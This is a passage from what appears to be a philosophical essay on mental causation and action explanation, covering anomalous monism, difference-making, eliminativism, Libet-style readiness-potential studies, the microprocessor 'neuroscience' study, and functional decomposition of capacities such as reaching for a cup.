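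He defended the third by pointing out that when we decide what people believe, we try to make their beliefs as reasonable as we can. Physicists have no such standard for deciding what mass or charge something has. If he was right, no strict law connects the woman's decision, described as a decision, with her arm's going up. Yet a strict law must cover them if one causes the other. Davidson's solution was that the decision is also a physical event and falls under a strict law when we describe it physically. This view is called anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is physical, and anomalous because there are no strict mental laws.

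If the decision is a neural event, it causes whatever that neural event causes. But critics objected that it may do so entirely because of its physical properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but its pitch and loudness break the glass. Likewise, the woman's decision may raise her arm because of its electrical properties, and its being a decision to vote may have as little to do with her arm rising as the sound's meaning has to do with the glass breaking.

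Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer argued in 1987 that if the neural event that raised a voter's arm had not been a decision to vote, her arm would not have gone up. But a glass shattered by a singer's voice would still have shattered if her song had meant something different. Laws with exceptions can support such claims. For example, we know that a match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, even though struck matches often fail to light.

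LePore and Loewer's opponents proposed a stricter test, in which we remove the decision's mental property and keep all its physical ones. The arm would presumably still rise. LePore and Loewer accepted this but thought physical properties would fail the same test. If we kept the decision and changed its physical properties, the arm would normally still rise, and nobody concludes that the physical properties are irrelevant. Louise Antony objected that Davidson isn't entitled to this answer. If the mental is as lawless as he says, we can't tell what the decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different.

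The stricter test is a poor one for anyone who accepts supervenience, as Davidson did. It is like asking whether the floor would have collapsed if every dancer had stayed in place but the floor had not been crowded. That situation is impossible, so the test can't show that crowding was irrelevant.

Davidson thought the objection rested on a mistake. In his 1993 reply he held that events cause their effects, but not *in virtue of* any particular property. On his view, "mental" and "physical" are ways of describing an event, so asking which of them explains why the event had its effect is like asking whether it had that effect because someone described it in English or in German. This is hard to accept. A square paperweight leaves a square mark in soft clay because of its shape, and a deep one because of its weight, but its colour affects neither the shape nor the depth of the mark.

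### What makes the difference

A more promising reply rejects Kim's exclusion principle by considering how specific a cause should be. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, and the target's redness supervenes on it, so the exclusion principle implies that redness was not a cause. But the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too. Citing crimson gives needless detail and wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at another shade of red. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect.

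List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turned this idea into a test. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is too general to be the cause, because 100 mg would have failed. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked. "A dose of at least 150 mg" avoids both problems.

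List and Menzies applied the test to research by Richard Andersen's group on monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. A computer program predicted the target with 67.5 per cent accuracy from recordings of single neurons in an area that encodes plans to reach. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of impulses can produce the same average. Suppose one particular sequence realises a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. List and Menzies argue that if that sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The sequence therefore fails the second condition, that the action would not have occurred without its cause. The intention meets both conditions, provided that the monkey would not have reached without it.

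Everything depends on what happens when the intention stays the same and its neural realiser changes. The possibilities are as follows, assuming again that the monkey would not have reached without the intention:

| If a different firing pattern had realised the same intention | What makes the difference to the reach |
|---|---|
| The monkey would still have reached | The intention, and not the particular pattern |
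| The monkey would not have reached, and the pattern could easily have been different | The particular pattern, and not the intention |
| The monkey would not have reached, but the pattern could have been different only if circumstances had differed more | Both |

So the reply fails if the action depends on the details of the realiser. For example, a pigeon that had learned to peck only at crimson would not have pecked at another shade of red. Whether the exclusion principle holds is therefore an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each system. In the table's top row, the higher-level cause even excludes the lower-level one, which is the opposite of what Kim had in mind.

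Kim would have replied that he meant one thing's *producing* another, which is stronger than difference-making. List and Menzies complain that nobody has explained production clearly. If it only means that the cause is enough for the effect under almost any conditions, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not getting pregnant. Kim could still say that impulses travel along nerves and that nothing comparable travels from a want to an arm. That may be a fair point about production, but it matters less for explanation, because someone who asks why the monkey reached for the fruit usually wants to know what would have to change for the animal to do something else.

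There are two better reasons for caution. One is that the competing neural cause could be the average firing rate, which stays the same when the exact sequence of impulses varies. If this rate accompanies the intention in all relevantly similar situations, it passes the test equally well. The argument then shows that the cause is fairly general, not that it is mental. To separate the two, we would need cases where the same intention occurs with a different average rate, perhaps in another animal or after an injury.

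The other problem arises when an agent has a backup reason. Suppose the woman votes because she wants the motion to pass, but would otherwise have voted to please her employer. Her want fails the second condition, although it is the reason she voted. So the test can miss a real cause, and a defender has to add something about how the want actually led to the vote.

### Counting bits

List and Menzies' test shows whether something makes a difference. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel measures how much of a difference a system's present state makes to its next one, with a quantity called effective information. He argues that this quantity is sometimes higher for a coarser description of the system.

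Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. If it is in D, it stays there. An experimenter puts the system into each of the four states equally often and records the next state. We can measure her uncertainty in bits, where *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ *n* bits.

1. Over the whole experiment, each of the four states follows a quarter of the time. If she doesn't know which state the system started in, her uncertainty about the next one is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
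2. If she knows that it started in A, B or C, three possibilities remain, and her uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If it started in D, her uncertainty is zero. The average is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits.
3. The effective information is the amount by which knowing the starting state reduces her uncertainty, which is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can now group A, B and C into a single state, X, and rename D as Y. X always leads to X, and Y to Y. If the experimenter sets the system to X and Y equally often, she begins with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with none. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is more than at the finer level. If A, B and C are different neural realisers of one intention, this seems to make the intention a better cause than any of them.

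The objection is that the experimenter intervenes differently in the two experiments. In the first she put the system into A, B or C three quarters of the time, but in the second she chose X only half the time. If she had chosen X three quarters of the time, her initial uncertainty about X and Y would have been ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, and the gain would have disappeared.

She can also get the full bit without grouping states. Suppose she chooses D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. Her initial uncertainty is then ½ log₂ 6 + ½ log₂ 2 ≈ 1.79 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves an average of ½ × 1.585 ≈ 0.79 bits, so the effective information is again 1 bit. In general, if the interventions match, grouping states can't increase the information, because it only discards distinctions.

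Hoel uses every state equally often at each level so that the measure reflects how the system works, not which states happen to be common. But using four states equally often is a different intervention from using two equally often, so the comparison depends partly on the choice of description. In the example, both descriptions give the same number of bits when the interventions match. So once we know that the system was in X, knowing whether it was in A, B or C doesn't help us predict what it will do. That agrees with Yablo's point about crimson and red, but it doesn't show that the coarser state has any extra causal power.

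### Could there be no beliefs?

All these replies assume that people have beliefs and desires, which eliminativists deny. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a false one. In Burnston's summary of the view, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, this theory treats beliefs as structured like sentences and as leading to action through steps like those of a syllogism. Churchland thought that neuroscience had found nothing of the kind. He added that the theory had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness. He expected scientists to abandon the idea of beliefs, as chemists had abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off.

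Stephen Stich reached a similar position in 1983 by a different route. He described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who had been deeply shocked in her youth by President McKinley's assassination. After losing much of her memory, she still said that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to tell whether she believed that he was assassinated. Stich thought that we decide such questions by how closely other people's mental states resemble our own, and that this standard is too loose for science. He suggested that psychologists should classify mental states by how they interact and leave out what they are about.

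Malcolm's paradox seems to refute eliminativism, since someone who asserts that there are no beliefs would seem to believe it. Churchland compared this argument to a vitalist's claim that anyone who denies vital spirit must have it, because he would otherwise be dead. The critic of eliminativism assumes that assertion requires belief, just as the vitalist assumes that life requires vital spirit. This reply is reasonable, but Churchland still has to say what assertion is.

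A stronger objection, which Stich himself later made, is that a false theory can be about real things. People once thought stars were holes in the sky or lamps carried by gods, and astronomers corrected these ideas without concluding that there were no stars. Chemists, however, did conclude that there was no phlogiston. To show that beliefs are like phlogiston, an eliminativist needs a principle for how wrong a theory must be for the things it describes not to exist, and Stich came to doubt that there is one. People may therefore have beliefs even if no belief in anyone's head is structured like a sentence.

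### Dennett's patterns

Dennett defended the existence of beliefs without assuming that the brain stores them as sentences. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predict that it will act reasonably on those beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, something has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

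In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett responded to the worry that this makes beliefs only a convenient fiction. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the facts that is shorter than a complete list of them, even if the description contains some errors. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid, though none of them is about movement. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, unless it meets something, without calculating the state of each cell at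 every step.

Dennett thought of beliefs in much the same way. A person who knows that the woman wants the motion to pass can predict that she will attend the meeting, speak to doubtful members and vote. A physiologist who tracked every nerve impulse without noticing this pattern would miss something real. Dennett was less clear about how real he meant such patterns to be. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he noted that John Haugeland saw him as contributing to ontology, the study of what exists, but Dennett described himself as "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions" on such topics.

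Stich objected that people are often irrational, so we can't predict what they will do by asking what they ought to believe. Dennett can allow for some exceptions to the pattern, and we tend to notice irrational behaviour against a background of sensible behaviour. A more serious difficulty is that the same pattern could have very different causes. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* quotes Michael Dummett, who thought that a robot that behaved as speakers do would have as good a claim as we do to implicit knowledge of the language, even if it worked quite differently inside. Block disagreed, and imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox.

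A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and similar doubts arise in ordinary cases. If supporting the motion and pleasing her employer would each have been reason enough for the woman to vote, the pattern of her behaviour may not show which reason moved her this time. It is natural to think that the answer lies in how she came to vote.

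### Beliefs without a fixed mechanism

Another reply to eliminativism is that everyday talk of beliefs never committed us to any particular mechanism. Burnston calls this the implementation-neutral view. On this view, a belief is whatever state our explanations pick out, and scientists may discover that beliefs are nothing like sentences, or that bees have them. Peter Railton, for instance, treats beliefs as expectations about how the world will develop, which the brain learns from reward. Churchland's findings would then be evidence about what beliefs are like, rather than evidence that they don't exist.

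Burnston thinks that the more usual, implementation-specific account of intention, in which a system for practical reasoning forms an intention and passes it to the motor system to carry out, is probably false. One problem is that an intention to grasp the ice cream does not specify a grip, but the motor system needs one grip for a cone and another for a bowl. Another is that people seem to prepare several actions before choosing. In experiments by Jason Gallivan, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues, volunteers had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was the right one, and their hands set off towards the average position of the targets. Burnston takes this as evidence that possible actions compete until one passes a threshold. On his account, thoughts that we could put into words influence the competition but do not decide it.

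If so, "intention" may cover several kinds of state, including a verbal resolution, a mental image of breakfast and a learned link between a movement and its result. This is compatible with the implementation-neutral view, but Burnston thinks that if an intention can be any of these, citing one explains rather little about how the action came about. He recommends pluralism, according to which explanations by beliefs and intentions serve several purposes, and anyone who offers one as a causal explanation should say which kind of state is involved.

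How much an explanation needs to say about the mechanism behind an intention depends on the question. A woman's intention can explain why she voted for a motion rather than against it, whatever kind of state the intention was, just as a medicine's power to cause sleep can explain why a man dozed off at a concert. But someone who wants to know why she hesitated, or how to help a person who keeps failing to do what she intends, will need to know more about the mechanism.

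## What neural recordings explain by themselves

To find out why the woman hesitated before voting, a neuroscientist might record her brain activity while she made up her mind. Some people think that an explanation of her action becomes scientific only when it cites neural events that an instrument can detect. They need not accept the exclusion argument, since they may grant that her wants cause her actions but deny that talk of wants is science. If they are right, recordings from people who are about to act should explain something about those actions without help from psychology.

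### The potential that comes before the urge

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. A spot circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. The shift is too faint to see on a single trial, so the team lined up about 40 recordings by the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

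When the volunteers had not planned a movement in advance, the potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement. In a separate test, they judged that a weak pulse on the skin came about 50 milliseconds earlier than it did, so the urge may have come only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The potential therefore began about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the urge.

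Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to perform it, though he thought she could still veto it at the last moment. According to *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), the psychologist Daniel Wegner went further and used Libet's results to argue that our experience of causing our own actions is an illusion we construct afterwards.

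Both conclusions assume that the brain has decided to move by the time the potential begins, but the voltage doesn't show this. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued that the potential may instead accompany an urge, which can fade without leading to a decision.

The volunteers had also decided to take part before anyone recorded anything. If we ask one of them Anscombe's question, "Why are you flexing your wrist?", she can answer that she agreed to be in an experiment. The instructions let her choose only when to move, and she had no particular reason to choose one moment over another. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) points out that neuroscientists often define intentional actions as movements that no outside stimulus triggers. The woman's vote hardly fits that definition, because the chair had just asked those in favour to raise a hand.

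### Predicting left or right

Libet's volunteers chose only when to move, but in a 2008 study by Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, volunteers also chose which hand to use. In a brain scanner, they pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked, while letters changed on a screen every half-second, and then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A computer program learned to predict the choice from patterns of activity at the very front of the brain and in the parietal cortex, up to seven seconds before the reported decision. Since the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

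The program was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If its errors were equally common for both hands, its predictions removed only about 0.03 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which button someone would press. That is a poor basis for claiming that the brain had settled the choice seven seconds earlier, since its activity may only have been slightly biased towards one button.

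The lean may also come from the patterns people tend to fall into when they try to choose at random, such as switching hands too often. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program using only a person's previous presses could predict choices in a similar task about as well as the brain scans had. The scanner may therefore have detected traces of earlier presses.

Still, neural activity seems to build up well before people move. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports a build-up over several seconds in sensory, association and motor regions, but it is hard to say what is building up.

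### A slope that averaging can produce

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the early part of the readiness potential may not be a sign of preparing or deciding at all. Their model is a leaky accumulator. Some quantity *x* in the motor system changes over a short time Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

*I* is a weak, steady input from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which *x* leaks away. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold.

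Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 0.1 per second, *k* is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the person would never move. With noise, *x* varies around 0.2 until a run of upward fluctuations carries it to 0.3.

We can now average backwards from the movement, as Libet did. If we take the moments when *x* is 0.3, its average value *t* seconds earlier is 0.2 + 0.1*e*^(−*t*/2).

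| Seconds before *x* stands at 0.3 | Average value of *x* |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

If we count only the first time *x* reaches the threshold on each trial, the earlier figures are somewhat lower, but the average still climbs gradually. (The recorded voltage becomes more negative instead of rising, which changes only the sign.) Yet no preparation began four or two seconds beforehand. The average climbs because we selected moments when *x* was high, and a slowly changing quantity is usually fairly high just before it peaks.

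Schurger and his colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to press a button whenever they liked, but to press at once if they heard a click. If *x* fluctuates all the time, a click that comes when it is already high should produce a quick response. The fastest responses did tend to follow a slow drift in voltage that resembled the start of a readiness potential, even though the volunteers could not have been preparing for the unpredictable clicks.

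On this model, the decision to move occurs when *x* crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that Schurger's team put this at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge. Libet's long gap between decision and awareness then disappears. This timing doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement, since the crossing is a neural event too, and two things can happen at about the same time without one causing the other.

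### What were the volunteers deciding?

The same averaged recording is compatible with at least three accounts of what the volunteers were doing:

| What the volunteer is doing while she waits | What the early potential is | When she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a movement ready | Motor preparation | By the time the potential begins |
| Deciding, without yet being aware of it | An unconscious decision | When the potential begins |
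| Waiting, with a standing intention to move at some point | An average of fluctuations that ended in a movement | When the threshold is crossed |

*Probing for intentions* reports that the potential usually starts around two seconds before the movement and that its role in starting an action is still contested. The paper concludes that the early potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

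Some experiments have narrowed the possible explanations by changing the task. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target on a screen, but let them skip the wait. In some blocks people chose when to skip, and in others they skipped on instruction. The movements were equally frequent and came at similar times, so the blocks differed only in where the decision came from. Brain signals varied less across trials as a skip approached, and the decrease was larger when people had chosen the moment themselves. This suggests that some consistent preparation takes place before the movement. The accumulator model could reproduce the result only with the extra assumption that noise decreases before a self-chosen movement.

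The noise may differ from what the 2012 model assumed. That model used white noise, in which each fluctuation is independent of the last, but fluctuations in the brain are correlated over long periods. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) works out how the accumulator behaves with correlated noise.

In a 2019 experiment, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities by pressing a button. Sometimes the choice affected which charity would receive a donation, and sometimes both received the same amount regardless. A readiness potential came before the choices that made no difference, but was largely absent before those that did. Voting on a motion is more like choosing where the money goes than like flexing a wrist for no reason, so we may learn little about it from Libet's recordings.

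All these researchers compared volunteers under different instructions or with different stakes. The comparisons are informative because we know what the volunteers had to do and stood to gain. Without that knowledge, the recordings would show only that one curve was steeper or more variable than another.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

A defender of purely neural explanation can blame these ambiguities on poor data. Scalp electrodes blur together the activity of millions of cells, and a complete recording might leave less room for dispute. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, a system that engineers understand completely.

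Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip in early home computers and games consoles. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the contents of small internal stores called registers or communicates with the rest of the machine. An arithmetic unit does the additions and subtractions. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections of its 3,510 switching transistors, and used the map to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a kind of behaviour.

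The researchers first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Then they damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. A researcher could mistake the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed for transistors specialized in producing that game, but each one serves simple operations such as adding.

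The recordings were misleading in similar ways:

- *Single transistors.* Some switched on more often at particular levels of brightness of the last pixel drawn, as cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they illustrated had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- *Regions.* The average activity of parts of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.
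- *Influence between regions.* Granger causality is a method that tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the store that holds results of arithmetic. For Pitfall it found no influence in the other direction, though there is one.
- *The whole chip.* The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of them matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but nothing in the analysis showed what those signals were for.

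None of this produced the description of fetching, decoding and calculating that electrical engineering students learn. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment.

The simulation was built from the chip's wiring and the behaviour of single transistors, and it could produce every frame of every game. A reductionist could argue that the chip had therefore been explained before the analysis began. But the simulation is as complicated as the chip, and someone who has run it knows what the machine does next without knowing why, or whether a chip with different wiring would have done the same.

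### What the neuroscientists left at home

The most common reply is that no good neuroscientist would work like this. Jonas and Kording described their test as a "naïve use" of the methods. Their simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they analysed ten seconds of activity as the machine started up without joystick input. They also admitted that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation.

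The choice of games is another problem, because Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor. Nobody could have found that difference by damaging the chip. Brains don't load their skills from a cartridge, so a brain lesion may well reveal more about a particular ability.

Neural recordings might reveal less than they seem to. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few that have trouble only with their displays. The damage overlaps at the video card, so she correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display anything, but she can't say how the card produces a picture.

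Jonas and Kording thought that better theories would have been the most obvious help in understanding the processor. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that their study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, not data. Appealing to a prior theory answers the charge that neuroscience can't understand a chip, but it gives up the claim that neural events explain behaviour by themselves, because a researcher who looks for an adder has already asked what the chip must be able to do.

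### Analysing the behaviour first

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, turned this point into a general argument:

1. To explain how a brain produces a behaviour, we must say which processes produce it and how they fit together.
2. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to different behaviours.
3. So learning which neurons are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour does not tell us what those processes are.
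4. We find out by working out what the task demands, and then designing experiments on behaviour that separate the possible processes.
5. So neural findings explain behaviour only in combination with such an analysis.

Some critics have complained that neuroscientists use vague verbs to cover a missing step in their explanations. A paper may report that silencing a circuit abolishes a behaviour, then add that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behaviour, as if this were a further discovery.

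Krakauer and his colleagues give the example of slow movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients lose dopamine, and drugs that restore it make them faster for a time. But this does not explain why a shortage of dopamine slows movement. Experiments on patients' reaching suggested that they give too much weight to effort when they implicitly choose how fast to move. Later researchers found cells in the striatum of mice whose activity varied with the vigour of movement, and the mice moved less vigorously when the researchers suppressed those cells. Krakauer and his colleagues think the mouse experiment makes full sense only in light of the earlier work on patients.

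Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers inferred that the monkey understands the other's intention, but they had not tested separately whether it understood anything. Their only evidence of understanding was the firing they wanted to explain, so the explanation was circular. Behaviourists found the same kind of circularity in explanations of behaviour by wants.

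The fourth step is the doubtful one. There may be ways to discover the processes without studying behaviour first, and Krakauer and his colleagues claim only that behavioural work should come first in most cases. Their argument also gives no special support to beliefs and desires. The account of Parkinson's disease balances effort against speed and accuracy, much like the cost function for pressing with two fingers, and Hull might have approved of it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, likewise ask for computational models that can perform the task, and think that experiments yield theoretical insight only when researchers use them to test such models.

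### When neurons correct the description

The philosopher John Bickle thinks neuroscience no longer needs such models. On his view, researchers explain a behaviour by intervening on cells or molecules and observing how the animal's behaviour changes. His best-known example is CREB, a protein that switches on genes. Mice with a faulty CREB gene can remember a training session for a short time but not the next day. For Bickle, the molecular pathway explains why some memories last, and psychological accounts of memory are useful mainly for finding such pathways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* also describes cellular and molecular work as increasingly encroaching on cognitive neuroscience.

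The strongest point in this answer is that neural findings can show that a behavioural description is wrong. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet when Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. Psychologists who had treated memory as a single ability had to recognise more than one kind. Packard and McGaugh found something similar in rats that seemed to be turning out of habit. When they blocked one brain area, the rats' behaviour showed that they had also learned where the food was.

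Electrical stimulation can also show that movements that look the same feel different to the person moving. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating patients' supplementary motor areas during brain surgery can produce an urge to move, or movements that the patients regard as their own. When surgeons stimulate the primary motor area, patients may feel that the movement was imposed on them.

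Research on sound localisation supports both sides of the dispute. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress suggested how an animal could locate a sound from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. He proposed that nerve fibres delay the signals from the ears by various amounts and that each cell fires only when both signals reach it together, so the cell that fires indicates the sound's direction. Researchers who looked for this arrangement in barn owls largely found it, and Krakauer and his colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it without Jeffress's idea. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different method and a different circuit. The success of Jeffress's idea in owls did not show how gerbils do it, and researchers had to study the gerbil's brain to find out.

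These cases show that neuroscience can contribute before the analysis of behaviour is finished, but not that neural events explain actions by themselves. Milner needed the drawing task to find out what Molaison could still learn, Packard and McGaugh needed to start their rats from the opposite arm, and the surgeons had to ask their patients what they felt. Bickle's own example depends on a behavioural distinction between remembering for an hour and remembering for a day.

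The neuroscientist György Buzsáki makes the more radical proposal that we start from the brain's own patterns of activity and ask what they do. He suspects that words such as "attention" and "memory" are inherited labels with no counterparts in the brain. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* replies that neural evidence does not rank above evidence from cognitive science, and that nobody can describe neural phenomena without background knowledge. Buzsáki may be right about some of the labels, and Milner's work did show that "memory" was too broad. But asking what a pattern of activity does means asking what it contributes to, and for many patterns that will be something the animal does.

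A ring of cells in the fly's brain comes closest to a structure that explains itself. Theorists had suggested that animals keep track of the direction they are facing with a bump of activity that moves around a ring of connected cells as they turn. The ring was originally only a way of drawing the connections, but in flies the cells that track direction do lie in a circle. Elber-Dorozko argues in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?* that whether this finding supports the model depends on how the structure came about. The circle is evidence for the model if the cells are arranged that way because it helped the fly's ancestors keep track of their direction, but not if the circle formed for unrelated reasons.

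## Explaining a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones

Researchers who record from neurons usually need to know what the neurons help an animal do. What philosophers call functional decomposition, or functional analysis, starts with what the animal can do. A psychologist first describes a capacity in intentional terms, such as the ability to reach for a cup when one wants a drink. She then divides it into simpler capacities, assigns each to a subsystem, and keeps dividing the capacities until every remaining task is so simple that a mechanism can clearly perform it.

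Supporters of this method agree with Hull that an explanation of intelligent action must not take intelligence for granted. But Hull wanted to leave purposes out from the start, whereas they let an explanation start with wants and beliefs as long as it no longer relies on them by the end.

### Valve lifters and camshafts

In *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), Fodor divided psychological explanation into two phases. In the first, a psychologist works out which internal states an organism must go through to behave as it does in a given situation. She describes these states only by what they contribute to behaviour, using words such as "memory", "motive" and "strategy". Her evidence for them is indirect, but Fodor thought this was normal in science. For example, if a star appears very active through a radio telescope but very dim through an ordinary one, an astronomer may conclude that it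 is bright and far away.

The second phase is to find out which mechanism has these states. A first-phase theory can't settle this, because any number of mechanisms could go through equivalent states and produce the same behaviour. The psychologist J. A. Deutsch thought his colleagues could ignore the question. His example was a learning machine in which the lasting change is a switch arm coming to rest. Knowing about the arm doesn't help us understand the machine's behaviour, since a different kind of switch would have served as well. Fodor replied that facts about the mechanism can at least prove a theory wrong, since a theory is false if the organism's nervous system can't be in the states it requires.

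Fodor used the example of a car engine to explain how the two phases fit together. The camshaft lifts the valves, so it is the engine's valve lifter. A mechanic who traced every movement in the engine would find the camshaft but no separate valve lifter, and it would be silly to conclude that nothing lifts the valves. Fodor thought people made this mistake when they traced signals from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles, found no motives along the way, and concluded that there were none.

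Fodor also claimed that "a drive is not a neurological state" is a necessary truth, like "a valve lifter is not a camshaft". This is less convincing, because although the job of lifting valves is not a piece of metal, the thing that does that job in a particular engine can be its camshaft. Fodor himself noticed that "mousetrap" can refer either to a function or to a mechanism. If "drive" is ambiguous in the same way, a drive could be a neural state in one sense of the word.

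### From a cup of tea to a muscle fibre

Suppose the woman at the meeting has voted and now reaches for her cup of tea. One could divide up her ability to do this as follows:

| Task | Simpler tasks |
|---|---|
| Get a drink of tea | Pick out the cup, reach for it, grasp it, lift it |
| Reach for the cup | Locate the cup and the hand, plan a movement, keep the hand on course |
| Keep the hand on course | Predict where the hand is, compare this with what the senses report, correct the difference |
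| Correct the difference | Make some muscles pull harder and others less hard |
| Make a muscle pull harder | Activate more of its fibres |

Planning the movement is already complicated. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, point out that the hand has to form a shape that fits the cup before reaching it, avoid obstacles, and approach at a speed that suits the grip and the cup's weight and fragility. The best grip also depends on what the person will do next. Someone who wants to carry a full frying pan may need to hold it differently from someone who wants to empty it.

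A subsystem that can multiply and add can predict where the hand is, though prediction may seem to require intelligence. The brain needs such predictions because signals from the eyes and the arm arrive late. Suppose the signals are a tenth of a second old and show the hand 20 cm from where it started, and the hand is moving at 50 cm per second. It must now be about 20 + 50 × 0.1 = 25 cm from the start. When the next signals arrive, another subsystem can subtract the predicted position from the reported one and pass on the difference.

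The selection of muscle fibres in the last row can be explained without anything that makes a choice. Each motor neuron controls a group of fibres in one muscle, and a heavy cup requires more groups than a light one. The physiologist Elwood Henneman discovered that small motor neurons need less input to fire than large ones, and they generally control weaker groups. If three neurons need inputs of 2, 5 and 9 units, an input of 6 will activate the first two. The muscle therefore gets roughly the right number of fibres, starting with the weakest groups.

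### Homunculi that get stupider

A traditional objection to explanations of this kind is that they put a homunculus, or little man, in the head. If a person sees because a little man inside her watches a screen, we have to explain how the little man sees, and so on without end.

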